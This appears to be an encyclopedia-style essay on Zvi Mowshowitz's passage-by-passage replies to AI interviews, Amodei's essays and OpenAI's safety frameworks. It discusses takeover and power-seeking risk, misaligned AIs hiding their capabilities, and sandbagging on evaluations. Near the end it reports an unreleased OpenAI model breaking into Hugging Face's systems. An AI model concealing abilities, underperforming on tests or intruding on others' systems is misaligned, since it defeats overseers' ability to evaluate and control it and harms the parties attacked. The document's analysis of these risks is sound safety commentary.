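# Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line replies to AI interviews, essays and safety documents

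## What the posts are and what they are for

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, follows developments in artificial intelligence. In many of his posts he answers a single interview, essay, paper or company document. He goes through it in order, quoting or paraphrasing one passage at a time and replying before he moves to the next. Below, "line-by-line post" means a post of this kind, and "source text" means the work he is answering. The term "line-by-line" is loose, since he usually takes a point or a paragraph at a time and skips some of them.

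Mowshowitz came to AI by way of games and trading. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally for about ten years and wrote about it to help pay the bills. The game's Hall of Fame inducted him in 2007. He later bet on sports, ran a medical research start-up and worked at the trading firm Jane Street, as he told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it*. Around February 2020 he began posting his analysis of COVID on his blog about reasoning. The posts became weekly, and hundreds of readers came to depend on them so that they could think about COVID less. As the series ended, he joked that weekly AI posts should take its place, and readers held him to it. He had worried since about 2007 that AI might threaten human survival. The weekly AI posts reached number 197 on 3 December 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the notes to a podcast episode of August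 2026, put his total output at five or more long posts a week.

As he did in his COVID posts, Mowshowitz reads the material so that others can read less of it, and they rely on him to choose what matters. In his Thanksgiving post, *AI #196* (2026), he thanked readers for trusting him to "curate and bring this information" to them.

He publishes on Substack, a newsletter platform, and copies his posts to other sites. The most important of these is LessWrong, a discussion forum of the rationalist community. This is a loose network of people who care about reasoning well and who were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI long before chatbots. LessWrong readers comment under the copies, and the site can recommend a post by marking it "Curated", as it did with *On Writing #3*, a 2026 post about writing. He also copies posts to WordPress, using a browser extension that he mentions in *On Writing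 #2*.

### Line-by-line posts, roundups and arguments

Each week Mowshowitz publishes a numbered roundup that sorts the week's AI news under short headings. *AI #196* has about thirty of them, on subjects from AI shopping agents to chip executives to machine consciousness. The roundups also serve as an index to his longer posts. In *AI #195*, on 19 November 2026, he announced that a post on an interview with the researcher Paul Christiano would follow the next day. A week later he linked back to that post, where he said he had covered the interview "in full". In *AI #197* (2026) he wrote that he had gone back to a "full seven-day schedule", and he pointed readers to separate posts, including ones on a new OpenAI model, on a measurement that OpenAI had published and on charitable giving.

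Mowshowitz also writes posts that defend one thesis, which he calls "effort posts" in *On Writing #3*. In these he tries to put together a clear claim and make something that will last, and he gets anxious about whether he still can. Roundups cause him little worry and feel more like "clocking in". He does not say which group the line-by-line posts belong to. They resemble roundups because the order of topics comes from outside, but they also resemble effort posts because each has a single subject, on which he often reaches an overall verdict.

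Two of Mowshowitz's posts from early 2026 show the difference. Both respond to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, released on 24 February. The policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* discusses how far the company broke promises by dropping earlier commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* sets that question aside and evaluates the policy as a new document.

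Titles don't reliably show which posts are line-by-line replies. Mowshowitz often begins the titles of these replies with "On", but the three *On Writing* posts are roundups of other people's advice, and "On Writing" and "On Your Marks" are also section headings in the weekly roundups. Nor do all line-by-line posts have "On" in the title. His December 2023 post about OpenAI's safety framework does, but his 2 May 2025 post about the next version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, does not. A better test is whether the post's headings follow the order of the source text.

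### What he answers

Mowshowitz often replies to podcasts. On 16 November 2026, Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, a 99-minute interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and called for a pause in algorithmic progress until the laboratories can secure their work. Four days later, Mowshowitz published *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, which has nine sections titled after those in the transcript. He told readers that Christiano's content mattered more than his own commentary this time, and advised them to consider the whole interview. Much of the post therefore summarizes the interview, and it is mainly useful to people who don't have time for the full version.

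His reply to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came less than two weeks later and contains far more argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) held that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He complained that Amodei asserts this optimistic premise more than he argues for it, but granted that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. He was harder on the "Race to the Top", Anthropic's strategy of adopting responsible practices so that competitors will copy them. He thinks the company's "top" is still badly inadequate and that the strategy also speeds up the race to superintelligence. A few passages later, he strongly agreed with Amodei's opposition to a federal law that would stop states from regulating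 frontier AI. Replying passage by passage lets him show which parts of the essay he accepts, which is hard to do in an essay with a single verdict.

Safety frameworks are drier, and few people outside the field read them. Mowshowitz went through an early one in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which he cross-posted to LessWrong under the name Zvi on 21 December 2023. He was glad the framework existed and said it had exceeded his expectations, but he found it vague in several places and thought some of its danger levels were too high.

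He replies to other bloggers' essays in the same way, though the clearest example is part of a roundup rather than its own post. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, published fifteen pieces of advice for new bloggers in *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*. In *On Writing #3* (2026), Mowshowitz paraphrased all fifteen and put a reply beneath each. Some replies are a single word of agreement. Others add a condition. For example, Alexander warns against writing explainers, and Mowshowitz replies that he would write one only if he expected to link to it often.

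### Writing to find out

Mowshowitz gave his reasons for writing in March 2025, in the first of his roundups on the craft, mostly by disagreeing with other people's methods. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen starts with a quick outline, often in bullet points, that already contains his points and conclusion, then fills in the details. Mowshowitz instead learns what he thinks by writing his ideas out in detail, and he holds that a person who has only bullet points does not yet know what they think. He called the outlines that schools teach "training wheels at best". Starting from the conclusion suits a writer who wants to communicate something already settled, but rationalists have long warned against writing the bottom line first, because a writer who has fixed the conclusion will tend to look for reasons that fit it.

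A LessWrong reader objected that Andreessen's mind might simply work differently, or that he might have done his thinking beforehand, in conversation. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Writing #3*, the forecaster Nate Silver similarly says that his first two drafts happen in his head and that writers vary widely in this. The objection is fair but mostly doesn't apply to Mowshowitz, who does not offer his process as a general rule. In 2025 he guessed that it would fail for most people and be excellent for some. His own preference seems firm. According to the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, he now has an AI model check his finished posts, but he would not let a model draft them even if it were good enough, because he does his thinking as he writes.

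Of his aims, this one best explains why he works piece by piece. The source text gives him the outline he does not want to write. He has to answer the small question each passage raises before he goes on, and he can leave his overall judgement until the end. The form also fits his working day, because replying to one paragraph of somebody else's essay is a small task. In the same 2025 roundup, he contrasted himself with the essayist Paul Graham, who writes tighter, more abstract pieces to make a point. Mowshowitz described his own writing as constant switching from one problem to the next, and said he had trained himself to do small writing tasks without holding much in his head.

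The writer benefits first, however. A person can explore at length in private and then publish one page of results, which many readers would prefer. The form also doesn't guarantee an open mind. Mowshowitz came to Amodei's second essay with a settled opinion of Anthropic's strategy, and going through the text in order didn't require him to reconsider it. But readers can see which sentences he applies that opinion to and judge whether those sentences deserve it.

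### Answering whom he likes, for readers who have not read the source

In the March 2025 roundup he also responded to the blogger Ben Hoffman's complaint that there was no place left for serious written discussion. Mowshowitz's solution is to hold the discussion on his own site, where he can respond to anyone he wants and ignore the rest. He added that he feels no obligation to engage on LessWrong when a commenter misconstrues him. This reason for having a blog doesn't particularly support replying line by line, since he could answer Amodei in six paragraphs on the same site just as freely. But it does make quotation more valuable, because Amodei can't reply within the post and readers see his case in his own words only in the quoted passages.

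One of Alexander's fifteen pieces of advice, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, is not to write a blog about other blogs unless the writer has new information to add. This could be an objection to all line-by-line replies. Mowshowitz replied that the post has to work both for people who have read the sources and for people who have not. A short critical essay usually works for people who have read the source, but other readers must take the critic's description of it on trust. A line-by-line post can work for both groups, because the quotations and paraphrases tell newcomers what the source says, while the replies give everybody else something new.

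Some outside evidence suggests that readers use the posts in this way. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, another writer's commentary on the 2023 framework, contains little summary and sends readers who do not know the document to Mowshowitz's post. One referral proves little about readers in general, but an opinion essay could not have served this purpose. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that most people should pick and choose from what he writes, and he remarked in *On Writing #2* that some quoted passages have to be there even though most readers will skip them.

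### Reaching the few who will act

Mowshowitz does not try for the largest possible audience. In *On Writing #3* he answers the economics blogger Noah Smith, who worries that Substack rewards writers for maximising subscribers. Mowshowitz has far fewer subscribers than Smith's 300,000 and says this is largely a choice. He believes that impact follows a power law, with a few cases accounting for most of the total, and that the cases that count come from "bringing key things to the key people who will act on that". He made a similar point in *On Writing #2*, saying that much of a post's effect comes from the right statement reaching the right person. His posts almost never go viral, and even the most popular draw less than twice the usual readership. The ideas spread when others quote or repackage them.

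This view rests on his own testimony. He told McKenzie that the blog lets him speak directly to people at the major AI laboratories and in national security, and in *On Writing #3* he mentions opportunities that have opened up for him. Neither remark includes an example of a decision that a post changed. Such readers plausibly exist and have more influence than their number suggests, but how much the posts have affected their decisions is unknown.

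Whether a line-by-line post suits this aim depends on who the key person is. An employee who helped draft a safety framework can look up a clause and find the objection next to its wording, which is much more useful to them than a general complaint that the framework is weak. A short essay is better for a legislator's assistant who needs one claim and one reason, and for anyone who will pass the idea on, since retelling will shorten it to a sentence or two. Mowshowitz has used the short form for this purpose in an article for *The New York Times*. He could not tell from his subscriber graph when it ran, but he valued it for reaching important people who are otherwise hard to reach.

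He does not do this more often partly because it takes so much work. In *On Writing #2* he says that a good piece of 500 to 800 words takes him much more work per word than a long one, and often more in total.

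## How a post is made, from choosing the source to the summary

### Choosing the source

Mowshowitz reads far more than he can answer at length, so he first decides which sources deserve their own post. He calls some podcasts "self-recommending". He used the word in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, his reply to an October 2025 interview with one of OpenAI's founders, for an episode he was plainly going to break down. The guest, host and subject seem to be enough for him to choose an episode. When Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, in August 2026, the attraction was a debate about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

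Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that he sometimes responds to people because what they say is important, even if he dislikes it. He follows about 500 accounts on X, and reads the ones that annoy him, such as the investor David Sacks's, to keep himself honest.

Mowshowitz may also reply to a text because of who is likely to read it. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz guessed that Amodei was writing for people who know the basics, have not thought hard about the subject and will listen because of who he is. He thought that for everyone else the essay mostly confirmed positions Amodei already held. He still replied in full, presumably because newcomers who trust the head of Anthropic will also absorb the essay's errors.

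### The podcast layout

His podcast posts open with a standing notice that explains how to read them. The top-level bullet points give the speakers' key points, and the statements nested beneath them are his commentary. Text in quotation marks is quoted directly, and readers should assume that everything else is paraphrase. Section titles come from the transcript or, in the Karpathy post, from YouTube. The notices on the Greenblatt and Christiano posts also warn that he has dropped some points, but the Karpathy notice does not. This bullet-point layout is called "nested commentary" below.

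A short exchange from *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* shows how it works. It turns on Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a very large number of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for long periods. In paraphrase, and set out as nested commentary, it runs:

- Amodei thinks that AI has not reached human-level generality yet, and that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone would know.
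  - We might not know. The AIs could be capable enough to hide the fact and misaligned enough to want to, in which case we are finished.
  - A laboratory might also build the geniuses, keep them for itself and conceal them from everyone else.
  - Apart from those cases, he is right.

The reply accepts the claim as a general rule and names two exceptions. In an essay, Mowshowitz would have to introduce the claim, explain why it matters and connect it to a larger argument, so he would probably leave out a point this small. He can include it in nested commentary because the bullet above the reply already introduces the claim.

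The main weakness is that Mowshowitz replies to his own paraphrase. He condenses because spoken conversation is repetitive and a faithful transcript would overwhelm the reader. But a reader who suspects that he has slanted the paraphrase must check the transcript. He makes the relevant passage easier to find by reusing the interview's section titles. In the Greenblatt post, he keeps all eight of Patel's titles in their original order and adds only an introduction and a closing section.

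In the post with the first of those titles, however, he tells readers that he will group the points logically instead of following the order in which the two men spoke. Patel is the sceptic, and Greenblatt argues that recursive self-improvement is coming. Grouping the points helps in a debate because speakers return to the same disagreement several times, and one reply can cover every instance. But it also hides who conceded what and when, which matters here because Mowshowitz later says that Patel seemed to have several moments of alarmed realisation as the conversation went on.

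Mowshowitz leaves out parts of his own replies as well as some of the speakers' points. In the introduction he says that many of his responses could grow into full posts. In the section on whose wishes an AI should serve, he calls the position that Anthropic should have its model Claude cooperate with actively harmful requests "basically kind of nuts", then says he probably needs to write a separate post explaining why. He also sets aside the episode notes and social media posts in which Patel developed his view further. Such cuts keep the post readable, but here they remove most of the argument for his verdict and the fuller version of the view he condemns. Anyone copying the method would do better to postpone the verdict until they can include the reasons.

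The Christiano post departs from the layout described in its notice. Mowshowitz considered Christiano's content more important than his own commentary, so he begins the first section by alternating a sentence or two of summary with long block quotations. He presents Christiano's case largely in Christiano's words, including the estimate that the risk of losing control of AI within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz gives most of his judgement in the introduction, where he remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

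Nested commentary uses indents to show who is speaking. Without them, it is harder to tell Mowshowitz's views from Christiano's. One summary passage includes the claim that progress has been faster than every prediction and that "even those of us expecting fast were wrong". The passage introduces a quotation in which Christiano looks back on his own forecasts, so the claim could be a paraphrase of him, an admission by Mowshowitz, or both.

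### The essay layout, worked on Amodei

Mowshowitz quotes more and paraphrases less when he answers an essay. He quotes a block of the author's text, often with an ellipsis marking a cut, and replies in ordinary paragraphs. He follows the order of the source text but writes his own headings, many of them jokes. For example, he titled the section on when powerful AI might arrive "Dario Doubles Down on Dates of Dazzling Datacenter Daemons". His headings are more fun than transcript titles but less useful for finding the matching passage in the original.

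Mowshowitz gives his verdict before quoting any of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He says that it is in many respects a good essay and slightly improves his opinion of Anthropic, but that it has two major problems. The first is that Amodei treats people who are more worried than he is unfairly, in places attacking a strawman, a weakened version of their real position. The second is that he does not call for strong enough action, since he ends by affirming that Anthropic will keep racing. The rest of the post gives evidence for this verdict, along with many smaller agreements and complaints. The charge of unfairness rests mostly on two passages.

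Early in the essay, Amodei asks people to discuss AI risk without "doomerism", by which he means believing that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about the risks in a "quasi-religious" way. He says some of the loudest voices caused a backlash by using language that recalled religion or science fiction and by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Mowshowitz replies that the word works as a slur, and he disputes the history. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He thinks the passage of time also contributed, because when nothing terrible had happened yet, people took that as proof that the warnings were overblown. He adds that resembling science fiction is no evidence against a prediction about machines that would themselves have been science fiction until recently. He also turns the charge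 around, noting that Marc Andreessen has called AI the Philosopher's Stone and that Amodei, whose company is named Anthropic, opens his own essay with a quotation from Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*.

Only some of Mowshowitz's reply answers Amodei's argument. His point about science fiction does, because how a claim sounds has no bearing on whether it is true. His jokes about Andreessen and Sagan show that Amodei's side uses the same language, but not that the language did no harm. On the cause of the backlash, he answers one assertion with another and gives no evidence. He concedes to Amodei that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake and that several proposed laws set their thresholds for computing power too low. He later grants that very costly interventions would need better evidence and wider agreement.

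For the rest, Mowshowitz relies on Greenblatt's published reply to the essay. Greenblatt accepts that some people argue for high risk in an unreasonable and sensational way. He objects that Amodei treats them as representative of that view, when a person can have sober reasons for thinking the risk is very high. This objection answers Amodei more directly than anything in Mowshowitz's own paragraphs, and Mowshowitz links to it without explaining it.

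The other passage concerns the theory that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. Amodei says its proponents mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He writes that one of its hidden assumptions is that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way, judging every action only by its results. He says real models have turned out to be messier and more psychologically complex.

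Here Mowshowitz explicitly makes the accusation of strawmanning and turns to the people whose position is at issue. He quotes a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and an explanation by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says the classic example of an AI that wants only paperclips was a teaching device. Such an AI ranks its possible actions by the expected number of paperclips. An AI with many wants ranks them by a weighted sum, for example expected paperclips × 2 + staples × 3 + giant mechanical clocks × 1000, plus a hundred more terms. The weighted sum is harder to explain, but he expects the same result from both AIs, since control over more energy and factories raises either score.

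Mowshowitz also cites Rob Bensinger, who pointed out that a book had already set out the actual position, and quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that Amodei never says which critics he means. Bensinger and Stewart have also both worked at MIRI, so they are reliable sources on what people worried about AI believe, but much less reliable on whether it is true.

Yudkowsky's explanation resolves Amodei's objections to "single" and "narrow", but not to "coherent" and "consequentialist", because an AI that maximises a weighted sum of a hundred wants is still the clean, consistent planner that Amodei doubts will appear. Mowshowitz offers two arguments of his own on that part. The first is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that reasoned from virtues or rules would also conclude that it should acquire some. The second is that current models are messy because of their limitations, and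 the messiness should disappear as the limitations do, as he thinks happens with people who become very skilled in one field.

The disagreement depends on this second argument. Amodei treats the behaviour of present models as evidence about future ones, while Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to behave differently and offers a single analogy in support. The quotations therefore show that Amodei misdescribed his critics, but not that the critics are right.

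In the next passage, Amodei argues more moderately that some AI behaviour will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and the combination is dangerous even if nobody can say exactly what would happen. Mowshowitz finds this obviously true and complains only that it is so modest. Amodei says AI could get out of control, while Mowshowitz thinks it will unless people act wisely to prevent it. A critic writing a short essay could easily have quoted the passage on narrow goals and left this one out.

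#### Agreements and a forecast

In some replies, Mowshowitz simply agrees. Amodei opposes selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or datacentres to the Chinese Communist Party, and compares such sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. "It really is this simple," Mowshowitz replies. In his opening verdict, he supported the export controls but doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing leads anywhere good.

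Amodei writes that "powerful AI", his term for the kind of system that would populate the country of geniuses, could be one to two years away, though it could also take much longer. Mowshowitz notes that "could" is weaker than "probably will", but worries that people will remember a failed prediction anyway, because Amodei has been less careful elsewhere. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at under 10% but above 1%, which he considers high enough to prepare for.

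#### What the long form adds

Greenblatt's reply to the same essay is a list that takes a few minutes to read. He agrees with the core message, lists his objections and then says what else he agrees with and appreciates. On the central dispute, his reply is at least as informative as the long post. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%, and at perhaps 20% even if Anthropic led the field by three months. Mowshowitz gives no such figure. Greenblatt also distinguishes what a reasonable government should do from what is possible with existing political will. He catches a factual slip that Mowshowitz did not mention, despite going through the essay passage by passage. Amodei wrote that AI could barely produce a line of code three years earlier, but Greenblatt says that was true four years earlier.

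The long form lets Mowshowitz cover more topics and lets readers check his criticism. Greenblatt deals mainly with takeover, timelines and relations between states. Mowshowitz also follows Amodei through biological weapons, jobs and the future of democracy, and some of his better replies are there. Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears about biological attacks is that few bad actors may actually use AI for them, even where it could help. Mowshowitz answers that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, so the first competent attempt could be catastrophic. Amodei also doubts that many AIs would keep one another in check, because they share training methods and could fail together. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that human balances of power depend on each person being in one place at a time, growing old and dying, none of which holds for software.

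The line-by-line format also lets Mowshowitz put other people's replies beside the sentence they answer. Near the end of the post, just after Amodei dismisses any substantial slowdown as untenable, Mowshowitz quotes Stewart's comparison of two statements. In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume that AI might prove very hard to make safe until it had enough evidence otherwise. In the 2026 essay Amodei says that much stronger action must wait for more evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The two statements put the burden of proof on opposite sides, and the comparison is some of the best evidence in the post.

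Mowshowitz answered Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in the same passage-by-passage way.

### The takeaways and the final edit

Mowshowitz's rule for a long post is that either the opening or the closing must hold the takeaways, because he expects most readers to skip parts of it. His reply to *The Adolescence of Technology* puts them in the opening. It ends by comparing Amodei's faith in last-minute rescues to Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, so someone who skips to the end gets the tone but few of the takeaways. The Christiano post also puts its message in the first paragraph, including even odds of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed.

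In the introduction to the Greenblatt post, Mowshowitz says his position is much closer to Greenblatt's than to Patel's, and perhaps further in the same direction. In the closing section, he explains what he thinks went wrong in Patel's reasoning. As Mowshowitz reads him, Patel believes that AI learns a task only from many checkable examples of that task, and so keeps asking which examples will exist. Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong question even for current systems. This diagnosis draws on the whole conversation, so it would have been hard to place under any single bullet.

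Since 2026, Mowshowitz has had one of Anthropic's models, usually Claude Fable, review the finished post before he publishes it. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI editing had finally become good enough to be worth the time. He asks the model to list typos, conceptual errors, facts to check, gaps or weak spots, and places where it disagrees. This takes about half an hour, half of it spent waiting and half making changes. One reader told him it felt strange to read his posts without typos. He also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but dropped it, because when it reported an error with 99% confidence, it was wrong at least half the time.

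Mowshowitz also uses the AI editor to test clarity. If it can't follow a reference, he assumes that many readers won't either, and then decides whether the reference is a bonus for regular readers or something the argument needs. He is wary of giving the model the same sources he reads, because it would then understand everything he understands and the test would stop working. He also wants it to form an independent opinion, though its independence is open to question on posts about Anthropic, the company that makes it. His list of checks leaves out the one that nested commentary needs most, which is comparing each paraphrase with what the speaker said.

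In the week before the August interview, he published one post without waiting for the edit, because the subject was moving quickly and a half-hour delay might have forced him to revise the post again.

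## Reading a company's safety framework clause by clause

Mowshowitz also goes through companies' safety frameworks passage by passage. Exact wording matters more in these than in an interview or an essay because their rules are conditional, and changing "all" to "many" in a condition can decide whether the company has to stop training.

OpenAI's framework, which he has reviewed twice, has the usual parts. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each kind of danger, it sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of a dangerous ability at which OpenAI must respond in a stated way. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing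 it. A model at the Critical threshold would open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, with or without the group's advice. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's commitments differ in strength. At the Critical threshold, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. It will also have outsiders test a model's abilities, but only if OpenAI itself thinks the release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible".

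### The first version, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. OpenAI would grade each danger as Low, Medium, High or Critical, before and after safeguards. It would release only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and keep developing only those that scored High or lower.

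Mowshowitz printed the same list of takeaways at the start and end of his reply. In paraphrase:

- He is very happy that the framework exists.
- He is very happy that it is a beta, open to revision.
- It is very vague and needs more detail in several places.
- It exceeded his expectations and has many great features.
- He and OpenAI can now "talk price", meaning they accept the idea of limits and disagree about where to put them, though they are often still far apart.
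- The Critical thresholds seem too high, and a mistake there could lose everything. The High threshold for autonomy also seems too high.
- The framework works only if OpenAI honours its spirit and does not game the measurements.
- There is a long way to go, as he expected.

His most serious complaint is about the Critical thresholds, and the cybersecurity section illustrates it. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) "across all software projects" without human help. A model would also qualify if it could plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

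Mowshowitz replied that such a system might be able to take control of civilization, and that he was not comfortable with OpenAI training one or keeping one internally. He wanted "all software projects" changed to a majority of them, or even a substantial percentage. This is a good objection, because a model that could break into nine tenths of the world's software would not meet the first test as written.

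His other amendment would do the opposite of what he wanted. He paraphrased the second test as requiring attacks on "all hardened targets" and asked OpenAI to insert "many". But OpenAI had written only "hardened targets", so inserting "many" would make the test harder to meet. He labeled his versions of the thresholds as paraphrases, but a reader needs OpenAI's table to notice the mistake, so he should have quoted the clause he wanted to change.

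He also objected to the timing. By the time a model reaches Critical, the company has already built what it feared, so he wanted OpenAI to stop when further training could plausibly take a model that far. OpenAI had partly covered this, since its duties began once it forecast that a model would reach Critical. But it would let training continue if safeguards brought the score back down to High. Mowshowitz replied "No no no no no!", because nobody knows that training such a model is itself safe.

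### The second version and the missing dangers

OpenAI published version 2 on 15 April 2025, and Mowshowitz replied on 2 May. He had reread his first analysis before replying and said he stood by essentially everything in it. He referred readers who wanted more depth to that post and concentrated on what had changed. He also warned them not to rely on OpenAI's change log, which he called incomplete.

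OpenAI now tracked only three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Mowshowitz's basic objection was that this approach covers only dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. He pressed the objection hardest on persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the tracked dangers. Fortune put the removal in a headline a day after the release, in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

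OpenAI explained that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, that it had other policies for them, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. In reply, Mowshowitz quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He argued that society could not cope with such a model even if it knew in advance. He guessed that persuasion had failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test because people can usually correct false beliefs later. He objected that they might not try, because the model would have persuaded them not to.

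Mowshowitz's reply is strong, but it may not address OpenAI's actual reason. OpenAI never specified which test persuasion failed, and its explanation refers to the definition of severe harm, so persuasion is at least as likely to have failed the severity test. Mowshowitz did not argue that persuasion could cause harm that severe. He could have cited OpenAI's own 2023 text, which described a model rated Critical for persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

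He also noticed that OpenAI had dropped its commitment to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on the list. This change is not among the twelve items in the change log. Mowshowitz thinks that matching each foreseeable danger with a safeguard can work for systems whose actions humans can anticipate, but will fail against one smarter than the people making the list. His claim about measurability is a little too strong, however. OpenAI had added "Research Categories" for abilities that do not yet pass its tests, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. These abilities do not have to be measurable yet, but OpenAI still has to name them, so the more important part of his objection, about dangers nobody has listed, still holds.

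He was less consistent about the release rules. He called the new treatment of High-risk models "a rather large retreat", but wrote a few paragraphs later that it was "not a functional change". The second judgement is right, because version 1 already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered its score.

### Two shorter treatments

In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash referred readers to Mowshowitz for a summary of version 1 and concentrated on recommendations. Most of the criticisms end with a concrete suggestion, so they are easy to check against version 2. Akash asked for examples of adequate safeguards, and OpenAI added an appendix of them, though it called them illustrative. OpenAI had promised one emergency drill a year, and Akash wanted them monthly, or at least five times a year. OpenAI instead gave drills a lower priority.

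Akash also wanted the head of the Preparedness team and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to have a veto. Mowshowitz had proposed a veto each for the team, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board. OpenAI granted none of this, and wrote that the advisory group cannot "filibuster". One commenter on Akash's post made the good objection that a company will choose different people for a job that carries a veto, and may prefer someone who spots fewer problems. The post doesn't discuss the cybersecurity thresholds or their phrase "all software projects".

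Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, assessed version 2 on the day of its release, 17 days before Mowshowitz. In his subtitle, he called it clearly better but "totally inadequate". His best point in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) is that OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk but never specifies what level of assurance is sufficient. Mowshowitz mostly doubts that the safeguards would work, which is a separate objection. Stein-Perlman also explained that testing a model's behaviour can't show that it is safe, because the model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none appears during the tests.

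The table shows how OpenAI's change log and the two reviews treated six changes.

| Change in version 2 | OpenAI's change log | Mowshowitz | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion dropped | Listed | Objected | Approved |
| Unknown unknowns dropped | Not listed | Objected | Approved |
| Promise of independent audits weakened | Not listed | Criticized the new wording only | Caught the lost promise |
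| Critical cyber test lowered from "all software projects" to "many" hardened critical systems | Not listed | Called the thresholds "essentially unchanged" | Found the threshold extremely high, but missed the change |
| Testing at every doubling of effective compute dropped | Not listed | Missed | Missed |
| Safety drills given lower priority | Listed | Missed | Missed |

Two of the omissions in Mowshowitz's column are surprising. He doesn't mention that the new cyber wording is close to the amendment he requested in 2023. He also doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped its promise to test its models every time effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) doubled. He had called that promise "great", since Anthropic then promised to test only at every fourfold increase. In version 2, OpenAI only commits to choosing "an appropriate checkpoint" during development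 if its forecasts justify one. Mowshowitz missed both changes despite rereading his old post, which quotes the original promise, so later readers can still see what was dropped.

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz disagree about unknown unknowns. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI dropped the category, because it "never made sense" and OpenAI had ignored it. If he is right about the neglect, dropping it changed little in practice. But critics can hold a company to a published commitment, as Stein-Perlman did when he pointed out that OpenAI had ignored its promise of audits.

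### The version in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force in December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document about its legal duties. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

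In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level, and linked to the April 2025 framework. It described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, but it doesn't seem to have published version 3 of the framework.

These events show why the strength of each commitment matters. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It apparently did not, but it had only stated an expectation, so it broke no promise. The duty to halt development was firmer, but OpenAI itself judges when its safeguards are good enough to end the halt. In August, some Astra training already met the new security requirements, while much other work stayed paused.

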